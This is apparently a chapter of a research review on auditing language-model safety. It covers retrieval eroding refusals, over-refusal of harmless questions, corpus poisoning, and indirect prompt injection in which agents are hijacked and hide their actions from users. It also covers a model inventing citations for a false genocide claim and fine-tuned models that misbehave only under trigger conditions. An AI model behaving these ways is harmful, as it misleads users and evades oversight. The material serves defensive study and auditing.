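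*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar et al., 2025) tested much longer inputs. It gave four models tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark in which a model uses simulated tools to carry out harmful multi-step tasks, and padded the input with up to 200,000 tokens. The padding was random tokens, fiction, Wikipedia text related to the task, or descriptions of other tasks.

When harmful tasks were padded with random tokens, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% without padding to nearly 40% at 200,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast's rate started at about 80% and was much lower at that length, but the paper gives the final rate as about 10% in one place and half the original in another. GPT-5's high refusal rate did not fall.

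Neither change in refusals is clearly a change in safety. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, so some of its new refusals may have come from confusion. Grok 4 Fast could not complete even harmless tasks at 200,000 tokens, so refusing less hardly made it more dangerous. The shifts also began only after several thousand tokens of padding. Length is therefore unlikely to explain much of the safety loss in a system that retrieves a few short passages, but it could matter for an agent that reads dozens of web pages. An auditor would have to test that agent at its usual input length, since these results don't predict whether it would refuse more or less.

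### Refusing and failing to find an answer

Phi-4's reply to the gardening passages showed that a model sometimes refuses only because it lacks the information to answer. A new document could remove such refusals.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser had Claude Sonnet 4.6 sort 4,065 refusals by reason. Refusals for lack of information generally became more common with same-subject articles, and more common still with random ones. Two people checked 100 of the labels and agreed with Claude about 85% of the time and with each other 92% of the time. In almost every disagreement with Claude, they thought the response was not a refusal, because the model had apologised for lacking the right documents and then given an informative answer. A program that looks for apologies would count such a response as safe.

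The clearest evidence comes from cases where the documents contain the answer, because missing information can't explain a refusal there. Poor reading still could, so the researchers also gave the models harmless questions with documents that answered them. All five models got between 82% and 92% right. Accuracy on these questions had a correlation of −0.70 with accuracy on the harmful ones, although the researchers had expected the models that read best to give the most harmful answers. With only five models, a correlation that strong arises by chance about one time in five, so it is only weak evidence that models that read better are safer.

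### When judge models disagree

The overall shares of responses that the three judges labelled unsafe were fairly close, but the judges often flagged different responses. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$
\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}
$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of responses to which two judges give the same label, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share expected if each judge assigned labels at random in its usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.66 for Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, and 0.47 and 0.48 for the two pairings with ShieldGemma. A version of kappa for several raters, which also included the accuracy labels, was 0.56.

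A kappa of 0.47 here means that the two judges often disagreed about which responses were unsafe. Llama Guard 3 flagged 14% of responses and ShieldGemma 17%, so they would agree on about 74% by chance (0.14 × 0.17 + 0.86 × 0.83). The kappa then implies that they actually agreed on 86%, mostly responses that both considered safe. Both judges flagged fewer than two-fifths of the responses that at least one of them flagged.

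The pattern across the four conditions was still much the same with each judge. Comparisons between conditions are therefore more reliable than the rates themselves, as long as the auditor uses the same judge throughout and gives it the same information.

Retrieval makes that last requirement easy to break. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five models as judges of the same responses, once with only the user's question and once with the retrieved documents as well. The documents changed 8.4% of the verdicts on average, which is close to the whole rise in unsafe answers that retrieval caused in Llama-3-8B. A single document was enough to cause most of the changes. Of 150 changed verdicts that the researchers checked by hand, 64% had gone from right to wrong. An auditor should therefore show the judge only the question and the response in every condition.

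### Fetching the page

To find out whether fetching matters, Nawal and colleagues held the page constant and changed how it reached the model. Their framework, AgentREVEAL, dates from May 2026. It uses 320 harmful requests and 1,405 real web pages, with saved copies so that every condition has identical text. Eight open models answered the requests, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full compliance. There were three ways of delivering the page, plus a baseline without one:

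| Condition | What the model receives | Mean harm |
|---|---|---|
| No page | the harmful request | 1.80 |
| Pasted text | the page's text and the request together | 2.47 |
| Fetched for the request | the page's address and the request together; the model fetches, then answers | 2.66 |
| Fetched a turn earlier | an instruction to fetch the page, then the request in the next message | 2.44 |

Most of the increase in harm comes from having a page at all. Harm rose by 0.86 points when the model fetched the page in response to the harmful request, and about three-quarters of that increase remained when it fetched the page a turn earlier. Harm averaged 2.44 with the earlier fetch and 2.47 with pasted text, so fetching added to the harm only when the model did it in response to the harmful request.

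Nawal and colleagues call this extra 0.22 points commitment bias. They suggest that a model that has already acted on a request by fetching a page is less likely to refuse afterwards. The bias appeared in all eight models except Granite-3.1-8B.

They also tested other explanations, using six models and the pages that came closest to fulfilling the request. In this test, fetching earlier lowered harm by 0.29 points. A harmless greeting before the combined request lowered it by only 0.10, so the extra turn explains at most about a third of the difference. Putting one unrelated exchange between the fetch and the request lowered harm by a further 0.11 points, and adding a second made almost no further difference.

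These checks weaken some rival explanations, but they don't establish commitment as the cause. Small models may do worse when they have to manage a tool and answer a question in the same turn. In a separate test of seven models, fetching earlier raised accuracy on ordinary trivia questions from 68.5% to 85.0%, which fits that explanation too. The effect also shrank as models got larger in the Qwen2.5 family, from 0.41 points at 3 billion parameters to 0.21 at 32 billion. Five of the six models tested through commercial services showed the same effect, but the sixth, DeepSeek-V3, was 0.37 points more harmful when it fetched earlier.

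Real agents can also decide not to search. SafeSearch, by Zhan and colleagues, found that Qwen-2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 14.3% of one set of requests without search, 27.3% when it could choose whether to search, and 51.0% when the software always added documents. Harm tended to be highest when a model wrote an unsafe search query. That doesn't show that the search caused the harm, because a model that writes such a query may already be likely to comply with the request.

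### Pages that argue against the request

Nawal and colleagues rated each page's stance from 1 (opposes the harmful behaviour) to 5 (provides the requested content). Even pages rated 1, which included safety warnings and counterarguments, raised mean harm from 1.80 to 2.25 when the model fetched them for the request.

This is the 25% average rise in harmful compliance that the paper reports. The figure is a relative increase in a score, so it does not mean that the models complied with 25% more requests. It is also somewhat arbitrary because the scale starts at 1. If the scale ran from 0 to 4, the same change would be a 56% rise. The 0.45-point difference is a better guide to the size of the change.

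In one case, Llama-3.1-8B refused to add a false claim of genocide to a Wikipedia article. After fetching a fact-check that debunked the claim, it wrote the passage and supported it with citations that were not on the fetched page.

The researchers argue that a page on the subject of a request activates harmful knowledge already in the model, whatever the page's stance. In support of this, mean harm fell to 1.72, slightly below the baseline, when they replaced the pages with irrelevant ones. The irrelevant pages were about cash-machine malware, an illegal drug and a software flaw, so text about crime didn't raise harm unless it matched the request. However, this test used only 15 irrelevant pages.

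In a second test, the researchers took 50 requests for which a warning page had raised the harm score and measured the probability that Qwen-2.5-7B would begin its response with a word typical of refusals. The probability was 83% without a page and 18% with the warning page. When GPT-4o replaced the harmful subject's vocabulary with neutral terms but kept the warnings, it rose to 65%. These figures overstate the usual size of the effect because the researchers selected cases in which it was already present, but they suggest that the subject matter was responsible for the drop.

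This seems to conflict with RAG-Safety-Bench, where same-subject articles clearly made only Qwen less safe. Much of the difference comes from which models each study tested. Four of the eight models Nawal and colleagues tested were from the Qwen2.5 family, and warning pages raised their harm scores by an average of 0.70 points, compared with 0.20 for the other four. The results agree for the three models that appear in both studies. Qwen-2.5-7B became much less safe, while Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B showed no reliable change. A relevant topic is therefore a danger for some models, but the 25% average depends heavily on which models the researchers chose.

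### What the additive formula describes

Nawal and colleagues summarise their results in a formula for the rise in harm above the baseline when a page is relevant to the request:

$$
\Delta H=\alpha+\beta B+\gamma\,\frac{s-1}{4}
$$

*B* is 1 if the model fetches the page in the same turn as the harmful request and 0 otherwise, and *s* is the page's stance. The effect of relevance is α, the effect of timing is β, and the effect of stance is γ.

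Each number is a difference between averages. For timing, β is 2.66 − 2.44 = 0.22. For stance, γ is the average for the most enabling pages minus the average for the warning pages, or 2.91 − 2.25 = 0.66. The researchers estimate α from warning pages fetched a turn earlier. The other figures imply that α is about 0.23, because warning pages fetched with the request raised harm by 0.45, which should equal α + β.

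The formula has to match the two ends of the stance scale, since γ comes from them. The pages in between are a fairer test:

| Stance of page | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from the formula | 2.25 | 2.42 | 2.58 | 2.75 | 2.91 |
| Harm measured | 2.25 | 2.73 | 2.71 | 2.71 | 2.91 |

Measured harm jumps as soon as a page stops opposing the request, then stays flat until the page supplies what the user wants. The formula is linear, so it doesn't capture this pattern.

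Even a perfect fit would not prove a mechanism, because the formula would look the same whether β reflected commitment or the difficulty of doing two things in one turn. Adding the terms also assumes that timing has the same effect with every page, but its effect fell to 0.12 points when the pages were irrelevant. The stance comparison has a further weakness because pages with different stances also differ in length, source and vocabulary, any of which could affect the score. The researchers acknowledge this and call the formula an empirical decomposition of contrasts, which is a fair description.

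### Whether the content matters at all

Yu and colleagues reached a broader conclusion, that the loss of safety is "largely independent of retrieved context itself". Their main evidence comes from three versions of a Wikipedia agent built on Llama-3.2-3B. Retrieving a single document noticeably lowered the first version's refusal rates and safety scores. The second version searched up to four times and took ten documents each time, but its scores were only slightly lower than the first's. The third used better search queries, which raised the share of relevant documents it found on a separate fact-checking test from 16.8% to 49.7%. Its safety scores were often slightly better than the second version's.

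In these results, the number of documents and the quality of the search made little difference. The content of the documents may still matter, because every version searched for material related to the harmful request. Yu and colleagues never gave the agent random documents or compared documents with and without the answer.

Another of their experiments fits poorly with the claim. When they gave the same model a retriever that matches meaning instead of words, its refusal rate fell from 97% to 68% on one test of harmful requests and from 82% to 36% on another. With the ordinary Wikipedia agent, the rates fell only to 86% and 65%. The two systems used different software, so the retriever may not explain the difference, but the size of the drop clearly depended on the set-up.

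Yu and colleagues also report that agents can behave less safely than models whose safeguards were deliberately removed. This was true for some models on questions about social stereotypes, such as whether men or women are more likely to be secretaries. Refusing such a question isn't obviously better than answering it with statistics. On both tests of harmful requests, the models without safeguards refused less often than the ordinary Wikipedia and web agents. The agent that searched by meaning was an exception, refusing 68% and 36% of the requests on the two tests, compared with 78% and 54% for the Llama model without safeguards.

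The three studies differ in ways that could account for much of their disagreement:

| | Indira Saravanan and Fraser | Nawal and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | five, with 7 to 14 billion parameters | eight, with 3 to 32 billion; half from one family | four with 3 to 7 billion, plus GPT-4o-mini |
| Instruction | answer only from the documents | do the task based on the page | search, then answer |
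| Tool | none | fetches one given page | chooses its own searches |
| Measure of harm | majority of three judges | GPT-4o score | refusal rate and score from one judge |

If one relevant document is enough to weaken a model's refusals, further documents would add little, which would explain Yu and colleagues' results. Their agents were also told to search and answer, which favours finishing the task, whereas Indira Saravanan and Fraser's instruction gave models a reason to stop when the documents lacked the answer. Model size may matter too. In Yu and colleagues' tests of Gemma models on harmful web tasks, the Wikipedia agent's refusal rate was 58 percentage points lower than the plain model's at 1 billion parameters, but 21 points lower at 27 billion.

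Rerunning Yu and colleagues' experiment with random pages in place of the agents' search results, and everything else unchanged, would settle much of this question. If refusals still fell sharply, the cause would be the agents' instructions or tools. Until someone runs that test, the evidence favours relevance as the main cause when the retrieved pages don't contain the answer, though models differ widely.

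### Mitigations and what they cost

Filtering the documents does little, as we would expect if their relevance is important. When Nawal and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 on their pages, it flagged only 39% of the pages that directly provided what was requested and 19% of the warning pages. Zhan and colleagues removed unsafe documents from the results of a search agent that they had fine-tuned to answer questions well. The agent's rate of harmful answers to the StrongREJECT questions fell only from 36.3% to 35.2%. Blocking unsafe search queries lowered it to 31.1%. Neither measure noticeably reduced the agent's accuracy on ordinary questions.

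Shortening the documents helps somewhat. In six of Nawal and colleagues' models, replacing each page with a 400-word summary reduced the rise in harm from 0.92 to 0.58 points, but giving the models only the most relevant extracts made almost no difference. The researchers did not report how either change affected ordinary answers. A summary will lose details that some users need.

Filtering the model's answers worked much better. It cut the share of harmful answers from 46.4% to 5.1% when models fetched pages, and from 24.6% to 3.6% when they didn't. But the filter also blocked 21% to 25% of acceptable answers with retrieval, compared with 7% to 9% without. All the requests in this test were harmful, so these rates don't show how often the filter would block answers to customers' ordinary questions.

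Fetching a page before the user makes a harmful request reduces harm slightly and, based on the trivia results, seems to improve ordinary answers. This order suits an assistant that opens a document at the start of a conversation. A search engine can't work this way because what it fetches depends on the request.

Yu and colleagues added safety instructions to their agents, with mixed results. On harmful web tasks, the instructions raised one Llama-based agent's refusal rate from 61% to 82%, the same as the model's rate without retrieval. On another test, the instructions lowered the refusal rate of GPT-4o-mini with Wikipedia from 85% to 76%. The researchers tested the agents on factual questions only without these instructions, so it is unknown whether the instructions make the agents' answers less accurate.

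The largest improvement came from further training. Zhan and colleagues rewarded Qwen-2.5-7B for correct answers to ordinary questions, safe and helpful responses to harmful ones, and safe search queries. Compared with training for correct answers alone, this reduced harmful answers to the StrongREJECT questions from 36.3% to 0.2%. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of ordinary questions, stayed at 54.9%. In a smaller model with 3 billion parameters, the rate of harmful answers fell by a smaller proportion, from 63.5% to 15.0%. The same judge model supplied the training rewards and graded the final test, so the trained models may partly have learned what that judge accepts. Retesting them with a different judge would show how much of the improvement depends on the judge.

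Maskey and colleagues addressed the opposite problem, refusals of harmless questions, by adjusting Llama-3.1-8B's internal activity while it answered. This reduced its refusal rate on those questions from 53.4% to 4.3%. Anyone who adopts the method should also rerun the harmful questions, because the adjustment may suppress correct refusals too.

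## Testing document stores that outsiders can alter or that hold private data

The retrieval tests described so far used documents that were neither tampered with nor secret. Many real systems read sources that outsiders can write to, such as web pages and incoming email, and some hold files that only certain users may see. This adds three risks that the model doesn't pose on its own. Someone can plant false text, which the model repeats as fact. Someone can hide instructions in a page, and the model obeys them as if they came from the user. The system can also disclose a private document to someone who isn't allowed to see it.

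### Retrieval first, then the model's response

Planted text usually does harm in two steps: the retriever returns it, and the model then follows it. An auditor should measure these separately, because they have different causes and remedies. If *R* means that the planted text reaches the model's input and *F* means that the model follows it, then

$$
P(R\ \text{and}\ F)=P(R)\cdot P(F\mid R)
$$

The figures in this example are invented for illustration:

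| System | Retriever returns the text | Model follows it once returned | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 30% | 12% |
| Better retriever | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| More obedient model | 40% | 60% | 24% |
| Both changes | 80% | 60% | 48% |

An attacker writes planted text to match particular questions, so a retriever that is better at matching may find it more often. A model that makes fuller use of its documents may also follow planted text more often. Both changes would look like improvements in an ordinary test. The two changes can interact, since a better retriever may also find correct documents that contradict the planted one, so the auditor needs to measure both steps again after changing either part. The formula also leaves out some harm. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) points out that planted text can push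 legitimate evidence out of the top results before the model follows anything.

Researchers call planting such text "corpus poisoning". Zhong and colleagues showed in 2023 that retrievers would return planted strings of random characters, but these strings did not steer the model's answer. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou, Geng and colleagues designed text that would both be retrieved and steer the answer. They chose 100 questions and a wrong answer to each, then added five texts per question to a collection of 2,681,468 texts from Wikipedia. The system, which used Google's PaLM 2, gave the chosen wrong answer 97% of the time.

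The researchers' comparisons with simpler attacks show why planted text needs both to match the question and to steer the model. Text that only matched the question filled all five retrieved places but succeeded 3% of the time, while text designed only to steer the model was never retrieved and succeeded 2% of the time. The 97% success rate comes from an extreme case, in which the system retrieved five texts per question and the researchers had planted five, so the model usually saw little else.

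### False text against newer models

The result also depended on how much correct information the collection held. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested 13 attacks with GPT-4o-mini. The main attack from 2024 succeeded on 62% of questions with the same Wikipedia collection. For most of those questions, the system had retrieved only one correct text before the attack. When the researchers added more texts with correct answers, the success rate fell to 11%, and when they added even more, it fell to 3%.

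Part of that fall came from retrieval, because the correct texts displaced some of the planted ones. But in the medium-sized version, another attack had a slightly lower retrieval score (0.40 against 0.48) and still succeeded 50% of the time. An auditor who measured only retrieval would have rated the two attacks about equally dangerous.

An auditor can test whether a false document misleads a model, separately from whether the model finds it, by guaranteeing that the document is retrieved. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built invented worlds with 15,476 articles and put one false article at the top of the agent's first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, although it could keep searching and other articles contained the truth. It made 6.6 searches and page reads per question, about the same as the 6.5 it made without the false article. Accuracy fell only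 from 98% to 93% for a small group of people using the same search tool. Because the facts were invented, the models could not rely on what they had learned in training, which probably made them easier to fool than they would be about familiar subjects. The test also doesn't measure how hard it would be for an attacker to reach the top position.

Newer agents are still vulnerable. In a televised consumer investigation in March 2026, investigators invented a fitness tracker and spread fake reviews of it online, and several chatbots then recommended it. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of deception in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, using ten agents and 72,039 real web pages. They promoted invented brands in three ways, with 770 planted pages for each. The pages simply asserted a claim, placed it in a natural-looking guide or review,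 or added apparent evidence such as certificates and ratings. The table shows how often four of the agents endorsed an invented brand after encountering it on a planted page.

| Agent's model | Bare claim | Natural context | Apparent evidence | Apparent evidence, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 38.6% | 51.6% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 47.6% | 46.8% | 42.9% |
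| Kimi K3 | 37.5% | 32.3% | 35.9% | 18.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 50.0% | 60.9% | 39.1% |

These are estimates of *P*(*F* | *R*), because Bi and colleagues left out runs in which the agent never encountered a planted claim. The percentages are consistent with about 60 counted runs per cell, out of 120 questions. If so, agents encountered a planted claim about half the time, and the rates over all questions would be roughly half those in the table. The standard error of each rate in the table would be about 6 points, which is too large to rank agents with similar scores.

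The warning in the last column told agents to be cautious about poisoned content. It reduced overall endorsements for all ten, though barely for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also increased the text they processed by about a quarter and made their answers slightly less useful.

Scoring also needs care because a model may mention a false claim in order to reject it. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) planted one passage for each of 100 questions put to a Llama-3-8B system. The attacker's answer appeared in 60 responses, but a judge model classified only 35 as endorsing it. With a defence called TrustRAG, the answer still appeared in 60 responses, so a text search for it would have shown no benefit, but the judge model classified only 11 as endorsing it.

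Dahal and Xiong also ran every question without the planted passage, with and without each defence. An auditor needs these runs to avoid blaming the attack for mistakes the system already makes, and to notice when a defence causes new ones. Their cautionary instruction backfired, raising endorsements from 35 to 61, so an auditor can't assume that a warning that helps one system will help another.

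### Instructions hidden in pages

A planted page can also contain commands, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. Many tests skip the retrieval step by placing the page directly in the model's input. To measure what such tests miss, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, altered product listings so that a shopping assistant would recommend the products. They compared direct placement with a full system in which a retriever chose ten products, the model reranked them, and the top five went forward for the final answer.

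Blunt commands to override the task succeeded about 44% of the time with direct placement but only 15% in the full system. The added commands made the listings a poorer match for the shopper's search, and the retriever dropped about two-fifths of them. Another attack's success rate rose from about 50% to 54% in the full system because its text resembled the search queries. This attack succeeded more often with a retriever that compares meaning (59%) than with one that compares words (48%). The two retrievers were tested on mostly different queries, but on the shared ones the meaning-based retriever still ranked the attack higher. Here the choice of retriever raised the risk, although Yin and colleagues tested only one small model, Qwen3-8B, which they picked partly because it was easy to attack.

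The largest test of stronger models was a public competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. The agents read email, wrote code or operated a computer, and the attacker controlled one piece of the material they read. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant.

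Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on this kind of vulnerability, since the hostile text always reached the model and attackers could see the preceding conversation. But some of the scoring rules lowered the rates. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent also hid what it had done from the user. Participants submitted only about 68,000 attempts for judging, and the rest counted as failures. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of those judged. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 0.5% chance of success on each would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

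*INFUSE* (2026) reports more recent tests in which a judge model found 19.6% of attacked runs compromised on average, while automatic checks found 15.4%. GPT-5 often treated the hidden instructions as a legitimate part of the job. It also completed the user's own task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a user's satisfaction with the result is poor evidence that the run was not compromised.

Reading the pages may not reveal hidden instructions either. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a large survey of real web pages in which most such instructions were invisible to human readers. An auditor should save the exact text that the model received and process test pages with the same software that the real system uses, because that software may remove hidden text. Guo and Wei (2026) built a benchmark for this purpose in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*. It follows social-media pages from collection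 to the final answer and includes tools that clean them.

### Counting private records that come out

Private documents can leak without any planted text. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) gives the example of a medical assistant that includes details of an identifiable patient in its answer to a general question about the side effects of radiotherapy.

To measure such leaks, an auditor can add invented records to a copy of the store and give each a unique mark, such as a random code. Testers then use an account with no right to those records, sending both ordinary questions and deliberate attempts at extraction. Software searches the answers for the marks. The leak rate is

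$$
L=\frac{\text{distinct marked records that appear in any answer}}{\text{marked records planted}}
$$

The marks in the records exist nowhere else, so a match in the model's output can't come from its training. A code detects only exact copying, so each record should also contain an invented fact that a judge can recognise in a paraphrase. The auditor should also log what the retriever returned. If it returned a forbidden record, the access controls failed, even if the model's answer included nothing from that record.

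Suppose that 12 of 200 marked records leak, a rate of 6%. If none leaked, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5% (3 divided by 200, at 95% confidence, if records leak independently), or 1,500 documents in a store of 100,000.

Published studies more often try to extract existing documents. *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) tested an automated attacker that could explore the database only through queries. One defence returned only documents very close to the query. Even at a setting that blocked about half of the relevant documents, the extraction rate was 24.6%. As the share of public documents mixed into the database grew, the early extraction rate stayed between 21% and 24%, but a measure of later extraction fell from 44.2% to 33.5%. Testing a store that includes public text could therefore make a private store look safer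 than it is.

Leak rates from different studies may not be comparable. *Privacy-Aware Decoding* (2025) used 250 extraction prompts per dataset and counted those whose answers repeated stored text word for word. By that measure, one record that leaks 100 times counts the same as 100 records that leak once each. An auditor should report both the share of prompts that cause a leak and the number of distinct records disclosed.

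An agent that reads company files and searches the web can reveal the files' contents in its search queries, so the auditor should look for the marks in those queries as well as in its answers. *Security of Deep Research Agents* mentions the MosaicLeaks benchmark, which has 1,001 research tasks that combine private company documents and the public web.

### What the test corpus must share with the real one

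The risk of poisoning depends less on the size of a corpus than on how many of its documents answer the same question. Zhang and colleagues made poisoning less successful by adding correct answers. A company's files may contain only one travel policy or price list, so little else would contradict a false version. The web has many pages about a famous product but none that correct false claims about one that somebody has just invented. A test on Wikipedia, where many articles may confirm a fact, could therefore understate the risk for both company files and the web.

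The auditor must also consider who can write to the corpus. In a closed company store, this may include employees and anyone whose emails or uploads the system indexes, while on the open web it can include almost anyone. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) found that research agents repeatedly relied on the same user-written pages from sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia. In a simulated takeover of an entire Reddit forum, poisoned material made up only 0.5% to 4% of what the agents retrieved, but their reports cited it 30% to 53% of the time. Excluding user-written pages stopped the attack but made the reports worse.

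A test should put hostile text only where a real attacker could. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the security company Gray Swan tested Reflection's Beam model using 85 recorded agent sessions and required hostile text to be in places outsiders could reasonably reach.

Tests of access rights need to be equally realistic. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) cites an experiment in which systems that retrieve documents before checking permissions exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. In another, database controls that used correct permission labels reduced leakage between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. Real labels contain mistakes, and some defences remain vulnerable when 5% to 10% of them are wrong, so an audit that labels every test document correctly can underestimate leakage in the system in use.

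A frozen copy of Wikipedia also leaves out how documents change. Editors of a live site may remove a false page, but the system can keep serving it until the next index update. Old documents can also cause errors without an attacker. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) concerns outdated documents that override answers a model would have got right. The test should use the real update schedule and keep superseded versions wherever the real store keeps them. It should also split documents as the real store does, since passage length can concentrate or dilute planted text (*Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, 2026).

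The share of hostile documents affects how well a filter seems to work. Yin and colleagues trained a detector that performed almost perfectly when half of the documents were hostile, but when only a tenth were hostile, about 29% of its alarms were false. Those figures imply it flags about 4% of clean documents. If only one document in 1,000 were hostile, about 98% of its alarms would be false, and staff would probably stop checking them.

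Auditors can reproduce most of these conditions in a private copy of the corpus. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) did this with the web, adding misleading pages to the pool that its agents searched without publishing any of them.

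## Who can run these tests, and how the results are used

An auditor only needs access to a model's input to test it with planted or retrieved documents. Fine-tuning tests require more access, which only the developer can grant for a closed model.

### What each level of access permits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes several levels of access. An auditor with black-box access can send inputs and read outputs. White-box access includes the weights, so the auditor can also inspect, edit and retrain the model. De facto white-box access allows the same work on the developer's servers, where the auditor can't copy the weights. Outside-the-box access covers the developer's information about the model, such as its training data, code and internal test results.

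A commercial fine-tuning service offers a small part of de facto white-box access, since customers can train the model but can't look inside it. For the tests in this field, the levels work out as follows:

| Access | Tests it permits | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | refusal tests, comparisons with and without documents, planted text | any change to the weights |
| Fine-tuning service | harmful and harmless fine-tuning, within the provider's limits | separating the model's behaviour from the provider's checks |
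| Full weights | every kind of fine-tuning, edits to the weights, probes, attempts to recover unlearned knowledge | the effect of the original training data |
| Weights plus the developer's tools and data | malicious fine-tuning with the developer's own software, retraining without chosen data | little, apart from what time and money rule out |

Auditors with too little access may be unable to explain a result. Fraser and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service and could only guess why it became safer.

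### Whether prompts are enough

Casper and colleagues argue that prompt access is not enough for a rigorous audit, even if the public will only use the model through prompts. An auditor who can only send prompts can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter around it. That matters if the developer later publishes the weights, because users can remove the filter. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Auditors can also use fine-tuning to look for abilities the model has but doesn't normally show.

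They also argue for access to the developer's code and settings. Developers may spend weeks or months learning how to fine-tune a particular model well, and an auditor who starts from scratch may run an attack that is too weak.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that prompt tests should be the minimum for any audit. They work on any kind of model, and their results reflect how the system behaves in practice. This position is compatible with the view that prompt tests are insufficient, since a minimum may not be enough. Prompt tests probably provide the most relevant evidence about a hospital's finished question-answering system, but they are much less adequate for a model that anyone can download and retrain.

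The UK AI Security Institute makes the strongest case for full access in that second situation. Its researchers' best guess is that full-access audits and careful selection of training data are two of the most important ways to manage the risks of open-weight models. A developer can't take back an open release, so it needs an accurate measure of the risk beforehand. In their later review of open-weight models, Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month.

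Developers worry that auditors will leak the weights or trade secrets. In 2021, Google also told EU lawmakers that there would always be better ways to check a system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. To limit leaks, they suggest letting auditors work through a restricted interface, or on site in a secure room, as more than 300 International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Auditors could also develop their tests on a mock model and submit them to run on the real one. Contracts and rules on conflicts of interest could work as they do in financial auditing.

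These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it. An interface that returns enough of a model's internal calculations may let someone reconstruct the weights. Designing an interface that is both flexible and secure is still a research problem. A tampering audit also produces a model without its safeguards, which somebody must store securely or delete. Neither concern matters much for a model whose weights are already public.

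The need for compute is a weaker objection to auditing small models. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) reports that a full audit of its fine-tuning recipes took minutes to hours of computing, and concludes that access matters more than compute for such recipes. This conclusion doesn't extend to frontier models, since even OpenAI lacked the capacity to fine-tune every rival of gpt-oss.

### Checking a customer's actual model

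Two other methods don't require a provider to guess how people will modify or use a model. The provider can inspect each customer's fine-tuned model before the customer uses it, or replay past conversations through a new model before release.

| | Simulated modification | Inspection of the customer's model | Replayed conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor tests | changes that somebody might make | a change that a customer has made | a new model's replies to past users |
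| What it adds | worst cases, before anyone causes them | behaviour tied to the actual training data | how often ordinary users will meet a problem |
| What it misses | whether anyone will make those changes | models trained outside the service | rare failures and new kinds of use |

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) presents an automated inspector for fine-tuning services. The inspector is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, with tools to read training examples, get a summary of the whole dataset, question the model before and after fine-tuning, and run a test of 330 harmful requests. It can also write short programs and adapt the harmful-request test to patterns it notices in the data. After about 20 steps it gives a risk score from 0 to 10, and the provider chooses the score at which to treat a model as malicious.

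The researchers tried it on eight models that they had fine-tuned with known attacks and five that they had fine-tuned on harmless data, auditing each model 20 times. An ordinary content filter had passed all eight attack datasets. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of audits of the harmless models, detection depended heavily on the inspector's tools:

| Tools | Audits of malicious models flagged |
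|---|---|
| Questioning both models | 1.4% |
| Standard harmful-request test | 19.4% |
| Reading training examples | 23.1% |
| Reading examples, questioning both models and running an adapted test | 47.7% |
| All tools | 56.2% |

This kind of inspection is valuable because the inspector can see the training data. Some of the models had learned from their training to misbehave only in particular circumstances, so they looked fairly safe on the standard test. An inspector that had read the data knew what to ask. Someone simulating modifications in advance has no access to a real customer's data, and may never think to test the condition that triggers the misbehavior.

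The 56.2% detection rate is not very secure, because the 1% false-alarm rate that goes with it rests on one false alarm in 100 audits, 20 on each of five harmless models. If the audits were independent, the true false-alarm rate could be about 5%. Raising the threshold enough to avoid that one false alarm cuts detection from 90 of the 160 audits (56.2%) to 10 (6.2%).

Most alarms would also be false in ordinary use. If one fine-tuning job in 1,000 were malicious, about 95% of the jobs flagged by an inspector with a 56.2% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would be harmless. Combining audits may help. In one test, another copy of the inspector reviewed ten audits before giving a final score. With only two tools, this version detected 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit.

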